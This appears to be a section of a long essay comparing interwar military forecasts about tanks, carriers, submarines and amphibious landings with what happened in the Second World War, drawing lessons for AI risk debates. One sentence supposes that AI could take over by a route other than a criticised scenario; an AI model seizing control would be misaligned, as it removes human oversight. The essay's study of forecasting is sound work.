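Conetta (2006), in *We Can See Clearly Now*, argues that this victory owed more to luck and risk-taking than to foresight. The Germans had planned a more conventional attack until the Belgians obtained a copy of the plan. Hitler then pushed for the bolder one, and most of the German general staff didn't see its potential even as it was succeeding. If the French had kept a stronger mobile reserve behind the Maginot Line, their frontier fortifications, they might have stopped the advance without rethinking anything else.

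A battle in June supports Conetta's argument. After receiving its orders on 30 May, a French infantry division with almost no tanks or aircraft dug in south of Amiens around fortified villages, in positions that could cover one another. Three reinforced German divisions, two of them armoured, attacked it five times from 5 June and took two days to get through. A weaker French division behind it held them up for two more days. Defence in depth was therefore a workable answer to armour, and ordinary troops could prepare it in a week, but France discovered this after it had lost its best divisions.

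Conetta also denies that the French were simply stupid, since they followed rules that still sound sensible. They studied the last war and resolved not to refight it, which to them meant no more massed attacks on barbed wire and artillery. They spent a larger share of their national product on defence than any other power between the wars. About a fifth of defence spending went on the Maginot Line, which most of them considered a technological marvel. They also planned around real constraints: their economy was by then about a third the size of Germany's, and they needed to hold out until their allies could help. Adopting the plans of de Gaulle, the boldest French reformer, would probably not have saved them. His proposed divisions had nearly twice as many tanks as the German ones that attacked France, and they were unwieldy. France could have had two or three of them in place of its six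 or so existing armoured and light mechanised divisions.

Robert Doughty, a US Army officer who studied the French army of the period, is more critical, arguing that its reliance on citizen soldiers and a defensive strategy contributed significantly to the defeat. Conetta replies that a defensive strategy did not require a slow army, because fast armoured forces could have served it just as well. Both reformers and conservatives had missed this because they associated tanks with attack.

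Conetta argues persuasively that the scale of the German victory depended on both a risky plan and French mistakes. He is less persuasive if he means that armoured breakthrough itself was a fluke, because the Germans achieved it repeatedly in the Soviet Union the next year. French airmen were also partly to blame, because they had followed Douhet in putting strategic bombing first and had neglected support for the army. The Allies had 1,610 combat aircraft in the theatre against Germany's 3,270, although France alone owned 4,360 modern military aircraft.

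### The all-tank version in the desert

British armour played too small a part in France to test the British theory. Kuo tests it against the fighting in Libya and Egypt between February 1941 and November 1942. If tanks could win without other arms anywhere, they should have done so there. The British entered almost every battle with more tanks, infantry and artillery than the Germans and Italians. Hobart had trained their armoured troops in Egypt before the war, and the open desert suited fast tanks far better than the European terrain for which the Germans had prepared.

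Kuo argues that both the German and British armies innovated, and that the British did worse because their innovation was more radical. He rejects the usual account, in which the British refused to innovate. He traces the British choice to a "wicked mismatch" between growing duties and shrinking means. After 1918 the British army had to police an empire that covered a quarter of the world's land, yet within two years the army shrank from 3.5 million men to 350,000. Its budget estimates fell by another quarter between 1922 and 1925. A force that seemed able to do everything with fewer men was very attractive, and the army let its older skills decay in pursuing it.

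The Germans had a small army too, but it had one main task, and its leaders always intended to rearm. They considered and dropped two radical schemes, Seeckt's plan for a small, mobile professional army that would strike before the enemy mobilised and a plan for guerrilla war, which failed in exercises. They then added tanks to the methods that had worked in 1918.

In the desert the British searched for German tanks to destroy them. The Germans would withdraw their tanks to lure the pursuers onto a screen of hidden anti-tank guns. Field artillery could have dealt with those guns, but the British had usually left theirs in the rear, and their gunners had no standard method for supporting fast-moving tanks. The standard British tank gun was not designed to fire high-explosive shells, so the tank crews could do little against the anti-tank guns, but they charged them repeatedly. Two British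 attempts to relieve the besieged port of Tobruk failed in May and June 1941. A third succeeded that winter with terrible tank losses, but Rommel, the German commander, took the town in June 1942.

The theory weakened the infantry as well. The army regarded the tank as the best defence against tanks, so infantry commanders demanded tanks of their own nearby, and the armour ended up scattered. In July 1942, at the first battle of El Alamein, infantry brigades captured their objectives by night, but their supporting guns and tanks got lost or never set out. German armour destroyed whole brigades at dawn.

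British results improved when the army went back to older methods. At Alam Halfa, in late August and September 1942, the British hid their tanks and anti-tank guns in a ridge and held their fire until the Germans were within 300 yards. More than 100 field guns then joined in. In October Bernard Montgomery opened the second battle of El Alamein with a rehearsed infantry and artillery attack of a kind familiar in 1918. He had forecast a battle of 10 to 12 days and told the medical services to expect 13,000 casualties. The battle lasted 12 days, and there were 13,110 casualties. He could forecast this accurately because the army had fought this kind of battle many times.

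Kuo's comparison of the British before and after mid-1942 is imperfect because other things changed too. The British received better American tanks and more anti-tank guns, and Rommel was fighting at the end of a very long supply line. But commanders at the time gave the same diagnosis as Kuo. Claude Auchinleck, the British commander-in-chief, blamed the defeat that led to Tobruk's loss partly on the armour's "failure to co-operate closely with infantry and artillery". Rommel said that the British armoured divisions, unlike his own, were "pure in race".

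Kuo also considers whether lack of money or the cavalry's attachment to horses could explain the failure. He points out that the Germans had even less experience with tanks than the British, and that most cavalry officers tried to make mechanisation work once the army ordered it. His evidence that removing the supporting arms did harm is strong, but his wider theory about overstretched armies rests here on one case because, as he acknowledges, he uses the German army only as a contrast.

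### The Eastern Front

The Soviet Union had an excellent theory of armoured breakthrough in 1936, but by 1939 it had largely destroyed its ability to apply that theory. In the four years after Tukhachevsky's execution in 1937, the government imprisoned or executed at least a fifth of the officer corps. In July 1939 a commission, influenced by a pessimistic reading of the Spanish Civil War, began to break up the large tank formations. The next month Georgi Zhukov, one of Tukhachevsky's ablest students, used nearly 900 armoured vehicles, close artillery support and more than 500 aircraft to encircle a Japanese division on the Mongolian border. Few people in the West learned the details of the battle.

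When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, its armoured divisions broke through repeatedly and took hundreds of thousands of prisoners in single encirclements. They penetrated and paralysed the Soviet defences as impressively as they had the French. But the Soviet state raised new armies and kept fighting. Conetta writes that the German spearheads could not easily keep going on their own for more than several weeks. They had needed only one week to reach the sea in France, but in the Soviet Union they faced worse weather and terrain and had much more territory to cross.

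By 1943 the Red Army had a countermeasure to armoured breakthrough. At Kursk it arranged its infantry, guns and tanks in great depth. A German force that broke through one line met another, while local counter-attacks hit it from the sides. Once the attackers were worn down, the Soviets launched large offensives of their own. In 1944 they broke through German fronts with infantry and artillery and sent tank armies deep into the rear, much as their 1936 regulations had set out. The Soviet version of the forecast fits the war as a whole best, because it assumed mass armies from the start.

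### Liddell Hart's account of himself

After the war, Liddell Hart claimed that conservative British generals had ignored the few people, including himself, who had predicted the importance of tanks. Most historians accepted this until the 1980s, when they re-examined the interwar army and found that it had favoured reform. Every head of the army had accepted mechanisation, and the arguments were mainly about how fast to mechanise. The generals had adopted much of what Liddell Hart recommended, with the results that Kuo describes.

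John Mearsheimer, an American political scientist, argued in *Liddell Hart and the Weight of History* (1988) that by the late 1930s Liddell Hart had come to believe that defence was much stronger than attack, and that he later worked to make people forget he had held this view. A paragraph in Guderian's memoirs credits Liddell Hart with the idea of the armoured division, but it appears only in the English edition, and Liddell Hart had asked Guderian to write it.

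Liddell Hart deserves some credit. German officers studied British regulations and experiments closely when they had few tanks of their own, and Conetta notes that Liddell Hart, almost alone among the enthusiasts, also worked out how to defend against an armoured attack. But his early books, his views in 1939 and his recollections after 1945 differ, and only the first two count as forecasts.

### What came true

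Fuller was right in his central claim that fast armoured forces could break through a front, reach the headquarters and supplies behind it, and paralyse an army that still had plenty of men.

The claim that small tank armies would replace mass armies was wrong. In September 1939 Germany had about a hundred divisions, six of them armoured. Most of the others moved on foot and used horses to pull their guns and carts. The armoured divisions led the advance, and a mass army did much of the remaining fighting and held the ground.

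Sceptics did no better. John Herr, the last chief of the US cavalry, said that "when better roller skates are made, Cavalry horses will wear them". He proposed carrying the horses to battle on trailers, but in 1942 the army removed him and gave up its cavalry horses. According to *An Army Caught in the Middle Between Luddites, Luminaries, and the Occasional Looney* (Johnson, 2018), American planners then assumed that their tanks would raid the enemy's rear and leave enemy tanks to "tank destroyers". They therefore gave the tanks thin armour and weak guns. One American army group lost some 4,000 tanks between D-Day and the end of the war in Europe.

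Germains was right about tanks without support, but a reader who agreed with him in 1928 could still have been astonished in May 1940, because other people had built a better force for the same purpose. Critics who find a flaw in one detailed scenario of AI takeover should likewise be careful not to assume that AI couldn't take over in another way.

British officers had also hoped that mechanisation would let them win quickly and with few casualties. Individual campaigns did become short, with Poland falling in about five weeks and France in six. But the war in Europe lasted five years and eight months, because states that were large enough, or well enough protected by sea, to survive the first attack built armoured forces of their own.

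## Exercises, war games and small wars as tests

British tank exercises settled little, because the losers could always blame the umpires, the budget or one another. The US Navy learned much more from its peacetime tests, some of which cost almost nothing. In the early 1920s, no fleet had yet fought another with carrier aircraft. Some naval airmen thought the carrier would become the centre of the fleet. Meilinger writes that most admirals agreed a fleet had to control the air above it but still expected big guns to decide the battle.

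Tests with real bombs had not resolved this. In July 1921 Billy Mitchell's airmen sank a former German battleship, the *Ostfriesland*, but the ship was at anchor, with no crew to repair damage or fire back. The navy also needed to know how often bombers would hit a moving ship, and what the enemy's aircraft would be doing in the meantime.

### Fighting on paper

Officers at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, fought imaginary wars against Japan ("Orange") and Britain ("Red"), with the United States as "Blue". In *Winning a Future War*, Friedman (2017) reconstructs these games from the college's records. In a large game, each player drew his ships' next movements on tracing paper, and a staff member copied them all onto a master chart. Players whose forces were out of sight of each other sat apart and could communicate only by written message, with a delay for sending and decoding.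 When fleets met, the director could move the action to a game board, where each move represented three minutes.

Under the rules, each ship had a "life", measured in penetrating hits from a 14-inch gun. The 1923 edition gave a large carrier a life of twelve hits. But two 100-pound bombs would wreck its flight deck, and it could not launch or recover aircraft until a shipyard repaired the deck. The staff revised the rules every year using reports from the fleet. They also umpired the fleet's exercises, according to the Hoover Institution, so they saw crews try at sea what the players had done on paper.

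A game's results depended on the accuracy of the numbers in its rules. In 1922 the college's president, William Sims, used its scoring method to argue that a new naval treaty had left the British battle line stronger than the American one. Friedman points out that the college had assumed too high a muzzle velocity for the main British gun. With a realistic figure, the American line came out ahead.

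### Striking first

In a war game in early 1924, Blue had to bring a convoy to the Philippines, and each side had one carrier. Orange's first strike lost eight of its twelve bombers to Blue's fighters and hit nothing. Blue eventually found the Orange carrier and dropped 66 bombs. Eight hit the carrier and destroyed its flight deck, so the Orange aircraft then in the air had nowhere to land.

Blue had a similar problem even though it kept its carrier. During one attack it had 41 fighters in the air, many of them short of fuel, and they could land only on the carrier. The rules allowed one landing every two minutes, so landing them all would have taken well over an hour, and 17 came down in the sea.

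Players also noticed that carriers fight differently from battleships. Battleships fire continuously, so a fleet that loses one can keep firing with the rest. A carrier's aircraft arrive together, in what Murray calls a pulse. Suppose two fleets have three carriers each, and each carrier's aircraft can wreck one enemy flight deck. If both fleets strike at the same moment, neither has a working carrier left. If one strikes first and catches the enemy's aircraft still on board, it has three working carriers and the enemy has none. The advantage therefore goes to the fleet that finds the enemy early and launches as many aircraft as possible at once.

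Joseph Reeves, who almost certainly commanded Blue's aircraft in the convoy game, later ran the college's tactics department and took over the fleet's aircraft in 1925. The navy's only carrier, the converted coal ship *Langley*, recovered aircraft slowly because the crew had to clear each one from the deck before the next could land. Reeves had a wire barrier put across the deck and parked the aircraft in front of it. Murray reports that within a year Reeves had raised the number of aircraft the ship could operate from 14 to 48. Later editions of the game's rules reflected the improvement.

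| Edition of the rules | Time between landings | Chance of wrecking an aircraft on landing | Time to land 36 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 2 minutes | 5% | 72 minutes |
| 1929 | 1 minute | 3% | 36 minutes |
| 1933 | 30 seconds | 1% | 18 minutes |

Other navies did not copy the method before the war. At Midway in June 1942, three American carriers operated about as many aircraft as four Japanese ones.

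The games could also mislead. In a 1924–25 game, two large American carriers fought six small British ones that carried about as many aircraft in total. The Americans wrecked four British flight decks, but the British wrecked both American decks and controlled the air with their two remaining carriers. The college concluded that the navy needed many small carriers. That conclusion depended partly on a rule that torpedo bombers took off slowly, which meant several ships could launch a large strike faster than one. By 1933 a torpedo bomber needed only 15 seconds to take off, and much of the small carriers' advantage had disappeared.

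### The raid on the Panama Canal

Most years the navy also held a "Fleet Problem", in which two real fleets manoeuvred against each other and umpires decided who had hit whom. According to MacDonald's *Flattops in the War Games*, the first four had no real carrier, and the first to take part, *Langley*, joined in March 1925. Two much larger carriers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, were ready for the ninth, in January 1929, when one fleet had to defend the Panama Canal against the other.

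The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX* describes how Reeves took *Saratoga* and a single cruiser on a long detour around the defenders. *Saratoga* was 140 miles from the canal when it began launching 70 aircraft before dawn on 26 January. The aircraft surprised the defenders at about seven o'clock, and the umpires ruled that the attack had destroyed two sets of locks.

Soon afterwards the defenders' battleships came upon *Saratoga* at fairly close range, and the umpires ruled her sunk. Then a submarine "sank" her again. The day before, battleships had emerged from a squall and opened fire on *Lexington* while she was launching aircraft. She should have counted as sunk too, but the umpires called her damaged to keep her in the exercise. Henry Wiley, who commanded the whole fleet, worried afterwards about how much danger the carriers had been in. William Pratt, who had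 led the attackers, thought that closing the canal would have been worth the loss of *Saratoga*. The exercise supported both views, because it showed that carriers could strike hard but were easy to lose.

Japanese officers also used war games and, according to CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow*, came to treat the results as evidence of what would happen. CIMSEC adds that they changed parts of the Pearl Harbor plan after gaming it, but did not re-examine a critical element of the Midway plan after gaming that. The Japanese airman Mitsuo Fuchida, who is not always a reliable witness, wrote that an umpire in the Midway game ruled that nine bomb hits had sunk two Japanese carriers. The admiral in charge, Matome Ugaki, reduced the hits to three, which saved one carrier, and later brought the other back into play. American umpires had also spared carriers in 1929, but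 they did so to keep an exercise going, and the admirals went on to discuss the losses, whereas Ugaki was testing a plan that the fleet was about to carry out.

### A game that sank the war plan

For years American officers had considered sailing straight across the Pacific to the Philippines and beating the Japanese fleet there. The college tested this idea in a war game in 1933. In the game, Japanese aircraft and submarines attacked the American fleet on its way through the islands that Japan controlled. Blue, the American side, reached the southern Philippines still stronger than Orange, the Japanese side, but torpedoes had damaged most of Blue's battleships.

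Wilbur van Auken, the college's head of research, pointed out that these ships would stay afloat only as long as their pumps kept running. The nearest dock that could repair them was in Hawaii, while Orange's damaged ships could reach shipyards at home. Orange would therefore end up stronger, as though it had won the battle. The college's president sent the analysis to the head of the navy. This was the only game Friedman found in the war planners' files that had been sent to the head of the navy. By 1935 the joint war plan no longer called for the fleet to relieve the Philippines. Instead, the fleet would advance in steps and capture island bases on the way.

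### What the games missed

Chester Nimitz, who commanded in the Pacific during the war, said afterwards that the games had covered everything that happened there except the kamikazes, Japanese pilots who deliberately crashed into ships. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the college played so many games over twenty years that some were bound to resemble whatever happened. Despite that number, no surviving game included an air attack on Pearl Harbor. Attackers had successfully struck a fleet in the harbour during a fleet exercise in the early 1930s, but the real attack in 1941 still succeeded.

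Changes the navy made before the war are better evidence. Players in its war games kept running out of aircraft and crews, and as war approached the navy expanded pilot training. The Japanese trained few new pilots until 1944, by which time most of their experienced ones were dead.

In its games, the college took a position between the two camps on the future of the battleship. Under its rules, sinking a battleship still took big guns or torpedoes, while bombs could cripple a carrier. The college never predicted that carriers would replace battleships as the main ships of the fleet, as they did within months of Pearl Harbor, partly because the attack had put the American battleships out of action. The airmen were right about the direction of change, though Mitchell expected it too soon. It took hundreds of aircraft from several carriers to sink Japan's two largest battleships in 1944 and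 1945.

The rules also gave carriers little chance once the enemy had found them. They did not include radar-directed fighters, which the Americans used to destroy most of a large Japanese strike in the Philippine Sea in June 1944. Players often made torpedo attacks at night, but they had far more time to think than a captain deciding in the dark. The fleet could have given captains this experience at sea, but it seldom practised night fighting because accidents were politically unacceptable. In a night action at Savo Island in August 1942, Japanese ships sank four Allied cruisers.

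The worst gap in testing was probably the torpedo itself. The navy had developed a magnetic exploder meant to go off beneath a ship's keel. According to Friedman, it tested the device only once, and the result was misleading. American submarines went to war with torpedoes that often failed, and the navy did not correct the main faults until late 1943.

### Gallipoli in parts

Advancing in steps meant capturing defended islands from the sea, and Gallipoli had convinced most observers that such landings could not work. Allied troops had landed on that Turkish peninsula in April 1915 but never got far from the beaches, and the last of them left in January 1916. Murray writes that British staff colleges were interested in the campaign only as proof that such landings were impossible in the twentieth century. He somewhat exaggerates British neglect, because in 1938 Britain set up a small centre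 to develop landing methods. By then the Japanese army already had landing craft with bow ramps, which it used in China.

Gallipoli provided real evidence about amphibious landings, but it was only one attempt. Weeks of Allied naval attacks had warned the defenders, and most of the troops landed from ordinary ships' boats. No one could tell from the failure of the whole operation which parts of it would always fail.

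In 1921 Earl Ellis, a major in the US Marines, wrote a plan for taking Japanese-held islands in the central Pacific. He estimated the force that each objective would need and asked how the men would cross the reef, clear obstacles from the beach and get support from ships and aircraft. He argued that the troops had to be "skilled water men and jungle men" rather than ordinary infantry. The Marines' landing manual of 1934 divided the problem in much the same way, treating command, naval gunfire, air support, the journey from ship to shore, the beachhead and supply separately. Officers at the Marine Corps Schools in Quantico, Virginia, studied what might have gone differently at Gallipoli. The share of the course spent on landings rose from 25% to 60% between the mid-1920s and the 1930s.

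Because the landing method had distinct parts, the navy and the Marines could test them separately. In a series of exercises, they tried day and night landings, smoke screens, feints, concentrated and dispersed attacks, and different kinds of gunfire. Murray reports that planners concluded a landing force could not rely on deception and would need local superiority on land, at sea and in the air. This conclusion was inconvenient for the Marines, a small service with few ships or aircraft of its own.

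Friedman doubts that any of this work would have happened without the game of 1933. That seems too strong, because Ellis had written his plan twelve years earlier, and Nimitz had argued in a 1923 thesis at the college that the fleet would need to seize bases on its way west. The game probably did more to convince the rest of the navy.

Landings still caused heavy casualties despite the exercises. At Tarawa in November 1943, the tide was too low for many of the boats to cross the reef, and about a thousand Americans died taking a tiny island. The sceptics were also right about landings without enough support. At Dieppe in August 1942, a mainly Canadian force attacked a defended French port without heavy bombardment and lost more than half its men. But no enemy drove back a major American landing during the war.

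### Asdic and the surfaced submarine

British naval planners made the opposite mistake about submarines, trusting a defence that had not faced a hard enough test. German submarines sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping in April 1917. Convoys then cut the losses, and by 1921 Britain had what Moretz calls a "painfully acquired" advantage in fighting submarines. Its navy was also developing asdic, now better known as sonar, which sent pulses of sound through the water and timed their echoes.

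In 1937 the British naval staff advised that submarines should never again be able to cause a problem like that of 1917. Churchill wrote in March 1939 that the submarine had been "mastered". There was some reason for this confidence, since escorts regularly found submarines in trials. But many trials took place by day, in good weather and in a small area where the crews knew there was a submarine. Stephen Roskill, the official historian of the war at sea, criticised the navy for failing to practise the defence of slow merchant convoys. George Franklin's *Britain's Anti-Submarine Capability* (2003) argues that the interwar navy took the threat more seriously than such criticism suggests.

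Asdic was poor at detecting a submarine on the surface. Submarines of the time were more than twice as fast on the surface as underwater, and at night their low hulls were very hard to see. The Germans had attacked on the surface at night in the First World War, and Karl Dönitz, who commanded their submarines in the Second, recommended the method in a book published in 1939. In October 1940 his crews used it against two convoys within a few days of each other. They sank 20 of the 35 ships in one and 12 of the 49 in the other, without losing a submarine.

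Escorts later received radar that could find surfaced submarines in the dark, and long-range aircraft forced submarines to dive, which made asdic useful again. By mid-1943 the Allies had the advantage. The reassuring forecast was right that escorts could defeat submarines, but wrong that asdic would be almost enough on its own. More alarming forecasts that submarines would starve Britain into surrender were also wrong.

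Submarines did far greater damage to Japan. The War College hardly studied a submarine campaign, although several of its games had suggested that attacks on Japanese trade would fail unless submarines could sink merchant ships without warning. Most Americans considered that unacceptable before the war, and treaties forbade it. The navy ordered it within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. American submarines sank more than half of the merchant shipping that Japan lost.

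### Tanks in Spain

A real war can be a worse test than a game. In the Spanish Civil War of 1936–39, the Soviet Union sent the Republic a few hundred tanks with good guns, while Germany and Italy sent Franco light tanks armed mostly with machine guns. In October 1936, fifteen Soviet tanks broke into the town of Seseña, south of Madrid, but the infantry did not keep up and the tanks had to withdraw. At Guadalajara the following March, Italian motorised troops with light tanks got stuck on muddy roads, and Republican aircraft and tanks helped drive them back. In October 1937, nearly fifty fast Soviet tanks charged towards Fuentes de Ebro with infantry riding on top. The ground was soft, the defenders had anti-tank guns, and the attackers lost more than a third of their tanks.

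Observers could fit the tank actions in the Spanish Civil War to almost any theory. The French general Maurice Duval concluded that anti-tank guns had beaten the tank, which suited an army that already tied its tanks to the infantry. Dmitri Pavlov, who had commanded Soviet tanks in Spain, argued against large independent tank formations. Fuller, who visited Franco's side, blamed the quality of the tanks and how commanders had used them. Guderian thought the tanks were too few and too light for the war to prove anything about armoured divisions.

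Guderian was right, but he had believed in armoured divisions before the fighting in Spain, and he might have found reasons to dismiss a fair test that went against him. The war did offer narrower lessons, which held up well in 1940. Small anti-tank guns could pierce light armour, tanks with only machine guns could not fight tanks with cannon, and tanks that left their infantry behind got into trouble. These lessons did not show what several hundred tanks with radios, artillery and air support would do to a front. Judging an armoured division by Guadalajara was much like judging a long bombing campaign by three days in Barcelona.

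### What made a test informative

The better tests gave the opponent a real chance of winning. Orange's players at Newport were fellow officers who wanted to beat Blue, and the staff gave them equally good crews and aircraft. But in many asdic trials the submarine was little more than a target. An enemy free to choose when and how to attack would have stayed on the surface after dark.

A test's value also depended on whether anyone could report a result that embarrassed its sponsor. Van Auken told the navy that its plan for the Pacific would fail even if the fleet won its battle, and his superior passed the message on. The department that tested the American torpedo had also designed it, and was slow to believe the submarine crews who complained.

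The third requirement, that conditions should resemble real use, is harder to apply. A test only has to be realistic in the respects that the question depends on, so a game with tracing paper can meet the requirement even though it looks nothing like a battle at sea and the shells in Spain were real. The college could learn what would happen to damaged battleships thousands of miles from a dry dock by using a map, a reasonable estimate of torpedo hits and a list of repair yards. But the navy needed real ships in the dark to learn whether captains could tell friend from enemy at night.

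These criteria come from cases whose outcomes historians already know, so they need checking against other cases, including the evaluations that developers now run on AI systems. They also describe only how much a test can reveal, but people still have to act on the result. The exercise at Pearl Harbor took place at the harbour that was later attacked, the opponent could win, and the result embarrassed the defenders, yet the fleet was still unprepared when the Japanese attacked.

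## Which features of the reasoning went with accuracy

Interwar forecasts about bombers, tanks, carriers, landings and submarines differed widely in accuracy and in the reasoning behind them. Comparing them might show which kinds of reasoning went with accuracy. But these are a few famous cases with known outcomes, so it is easy to find patterns in them that may not be real.

### Eleven forecasts side by side

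In the table below, a forecast has the right direction if the outcome it described happened at all. Its size is about right if the effect was roughly as large as the author expected. A dash means there is nothing to score, because either the direction was wrong or the author gave no date or pace.

The last six columns describe the reasoning:

- Steps seen: people had watched each step happen on a small scale, in war or in trials.
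- Best reply: the forecaster considered what a capable opponent would do in response.
- Reactions: the forecast depended on how civilians or governments would behave.
- Stretched: the forecaster applied a number or a trial result far outside the conditions that produced it.
- Good tests: peacetime tests gave the forecast a real chance of failing before the war.
- Stake: the forecaster's service stood to gain if people believed the forecast.

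| Forecast | Direction | Size | Timing | Steps seen | Best reply | Reactions | Stretched | Good tests | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douhet: bombed civilians force a surrender within days | Wrong | – | – | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| British planners: 50 casualties per ton, 600,000 dead in 60 days | Right | Too high | Too soon | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Baldwin: the bomber will always get through | Partly right | Too high | – | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
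| US Air Corps Tactical School: hitting a few industries wrecks an economy | Right | Too high | Too soon | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Fuller: fast tanks break through and paralyse an army | Right | About right | – | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Fuller and Liddell Hart: small tank armies replace mass armies | Wrong | – | – | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Guderian: tanks succeed if the other arms can keep up | Right | About right | – | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes |
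| French army: tanks do best when tied to the infantry | Wrong | – | – | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| US Naval War College: carriers cripple each other early, and guns decide the battle | Right | Too low | – | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| US Marines: well-supported troops can take defended islands | Right | About right | – | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| British naval staff: submarines can never again threaten Britain as in 1917 | Wrong | – | – | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

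These scores are judgements, and some could reasonably go the other way. Douhet, for example, could earn a "right" for direction on morale alone.

Considering the opponent's best reply seems to be the most useful habit. Guderian, the Naval War College and the Marines did it thoroughly, and all three got the direction right. Of the four forecasts that ignored the opponent's reply, three were wrong, and the fourth, the Tactical School's, greatly underestimated what its results would require. This makes sense, because an opponent can make a forecast fail by blocking any one of its five steps.

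All three forecasts that stretched a number or a trial result made a large error. Only two forecasts had good tests. Both were accurate, and both came from American naval services preparing to fight Japan. Murray points out that American airmen developed their ideas with no specific opponent in mind and could not prove most of them before the war. The naval planners may have done better because of their tests, their definite enemy, or something else they shared.

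Forecasts gained surprisingly little accuracy when people had already seen each step on a small scale. None of the five forecasts with that advantage got the size right. The three forecasts that got the size about right rested on steps that people had seen only in part.

The table provides little evidence about the other two features. Only Douhet's forecast depended heavily on civilian reactions, so the case against predictions of mass panic has to be based on what happened in bombed cities. Nine of the eleven forecasts came from people with a clear institutional stake, leaving only two for comparison.

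### Counterexamples

A real observation can mislead forecasters if it comes from unusual conditions, and Barcelona is the best example. British officials had reports of modern aircraft bombing a modern city, which is about as good as evidence gets before a war, but the three days they relied on were far from typical. Asdic operators had also found submarines, but in calm water and by day.

Assuming that an opponent will make the best reply can mislead a forecaster when the opponent doesn't make it. Someone who expected the French to defend in depth from the start in 1940 would have predicted a slow campaign and been wrong, though the same reasoning would have worked well for Kursk in 1943. Fuller gave the defender less credit and was right about 1940. British air planners made the opposite error by crediting Germany with an implausibly large opening blow.

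Forecasts about how governments will react are not hopeless either. Most air enthusiasts assumed that countries at war would use every weapon they had. Albright found one exception, the British general George Aston, who suggested in 1920 that retaliation might "discourage" an enemy from attacking again. Aston did not say that fear of retaliation could prevent the first attack. But that fear is probably part of the reason neither side dropped gas on cities in the Second World War, and a forecaster could have predicted its effect only by thinking about how governments behave.

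Extrapolating from a small sample can also produce estimates that are too low. The planners described in *The Expected Consequences* based their estimates of casualties and property damage on the same few wartime raids, but they overestimated casualties per ton of bombs and underestimated damage to houses. A forecaster who knew only that the sample was tiny could not have told whether to raise or lower either estimate.

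France seems to be a counterexample to the value of testing. Its army ran trials and studied the fighting in Spain, but still reached the wrong conclusion. Conetta writes that the lessons of Spain "confirmed rather than upset their prejudices". The entry for France in the table is "Partly" because these were arguably poor tests, but that judgement may rest on hindsight. If the German tanks had got stuck in the Ardennes in May 1940, historians might now praise the French trials for their realism and dismiss Guderian's mock-ups.

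A better reply uses a standard that someone could have applied in 1938. According to CIMSEC, the US Navy designed its fleet exercises so that its own side was often likely to lose. An observer can check whether a test is designed that way without knowing how the next war will go.

The Marines had an institutional stake in their forecast, because they badly needed a mission of their own, but they were right that they could carry one out. Baldwin had no air force to promote and still claimed too much. People with opposite interests also made the same errors. Albright notes that campaigners for disarmament, who wanted to abolish war, made almost the same forecasts as the airmen who wanted more bombers, because both groups assumed very rapid progress and a permanent advantage for the attacker. A politician in the 1920s who heard the same prediction from a pacifist and a general might have taken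 the agreement as strong confirmation.

Insurers, who lose money when they misjudge a risk, also seemed pessimistic. In October 1936, Lloyd's and the insurance companies decided to refuse cover for war damage. That decision may have been sensible whatever they thought of the official forecasts, because a single war would have produced all the claims at once.

### Chance and selection

Six of the eleven forecasts got the direction right, counting Baldwin's as a miss. If considering the best reply had nothing to do with accuracy, the three forecasts that did so would all be right about one time in eight (20/165 ≈ 0.12). That would be mildly suggestive if the table had only one feature, but it has six. Even if all six were useless and independent of one another, at least one would look this good about half the time (1 − 0.88^6 ≈ 0.54). The forecasts also aren't independent, since Fuller contributed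 to two of them and four are about bombing.

Adding more famous forecasts would not solve the problem, because historians don't choose their subjects at random. Imagine 100 careful forecasts and 100 careless ones, with half of each group coming true. Historians like stories in which careful people are right and careless people are wrong, so suppose they write about 40% of those cases and 10% of the others. Their books will then contain 20 careful hits, 5 careful misses, 5 careless hits and 20 careless misses. A reader would conclude that careful forecasters are right 80% of the time and careless ones 20%, even though both groups were right half the time.

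People who argue about AI have the same trouble with their examples. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord lists cases in which experts badly misjudged a new technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had used some of the same cases in a 2017 essay. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms, and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction almost immediately afterwards. Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" a few years before he produced one. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in 1903.

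All three stories are less clear than they look. Rutherford's dismissal helped prompt Szilard's idea, so the timing was no coincidence, and Rutherford may have been playing down the prospect on purpose. When someone asked Fermi what he meant by "remote", he said about 10%, and events that unlikely do sometimes happen. The evidence for Wright's gloomy prediction is his own recollection in 1908. Ord acknowledges such complications in his footnotes.

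Even if the stories were perfectly clear, they wouldn't show how often experts are wrong, because someone picked them for being embarrassing. Anyone who searches the history of technology for expert blunders will find a few, whether experts are wrong 1% of the time or 50%. One defence of the examples is that few inventions have been this important. If there have been a hundred, and aircraft and nuclear energy both took leading experts by surprise, then at least 2% of such inventions did.

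That is a good answer to anyone who thinks an expert's confident dismissal settles the matter, but it shows only that experts can be wrong and is little evidence of how often they are. Similarly, people who doubt that AI is dangerous can use the knock-out blow to show that a widely shared fear can be mistaken, but not how often such fears are. A fairer sample would start with a list of warnings that someone compiled without knowing how they turned out. It could also record whether the people building each technology shared the fear.

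### Knowing how it ended

Hindsight bias affects the scores for reasoning as well as accuracy. Baldwin thought hard about fighters, but he gets only "Partly" for considering the best reply because he missed the early warning that radar later supplied. If radio echoes had proved too faint to use, the same speech might have earned a "Yes". The Tactical School's instructors lose marks for ignoring the ways German industry adapted, which are obvious now to anyone who has read about Schweinfurt.

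Conetta describes the same distortion in histories of military innovation. After a new idea succeeds in war, historians tend to credit the victory to vision and treat the earlier doubts as if they had little basis. Murray adds that historians who work backwards from an event such as the breakthrough on the Meuse can easily find decisions that led to it, but tend to leave out the accidents and the arguments that might have gone another way.

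A better method would be to have several readers who did not know the outcome score the reasoning in the original documents independently, then compare their scores with events. This is nearly impossible for the Second World War, because any reader would recognise Douhet. It might work for obscure forecasts about smaller wars.

### Albright's comparison

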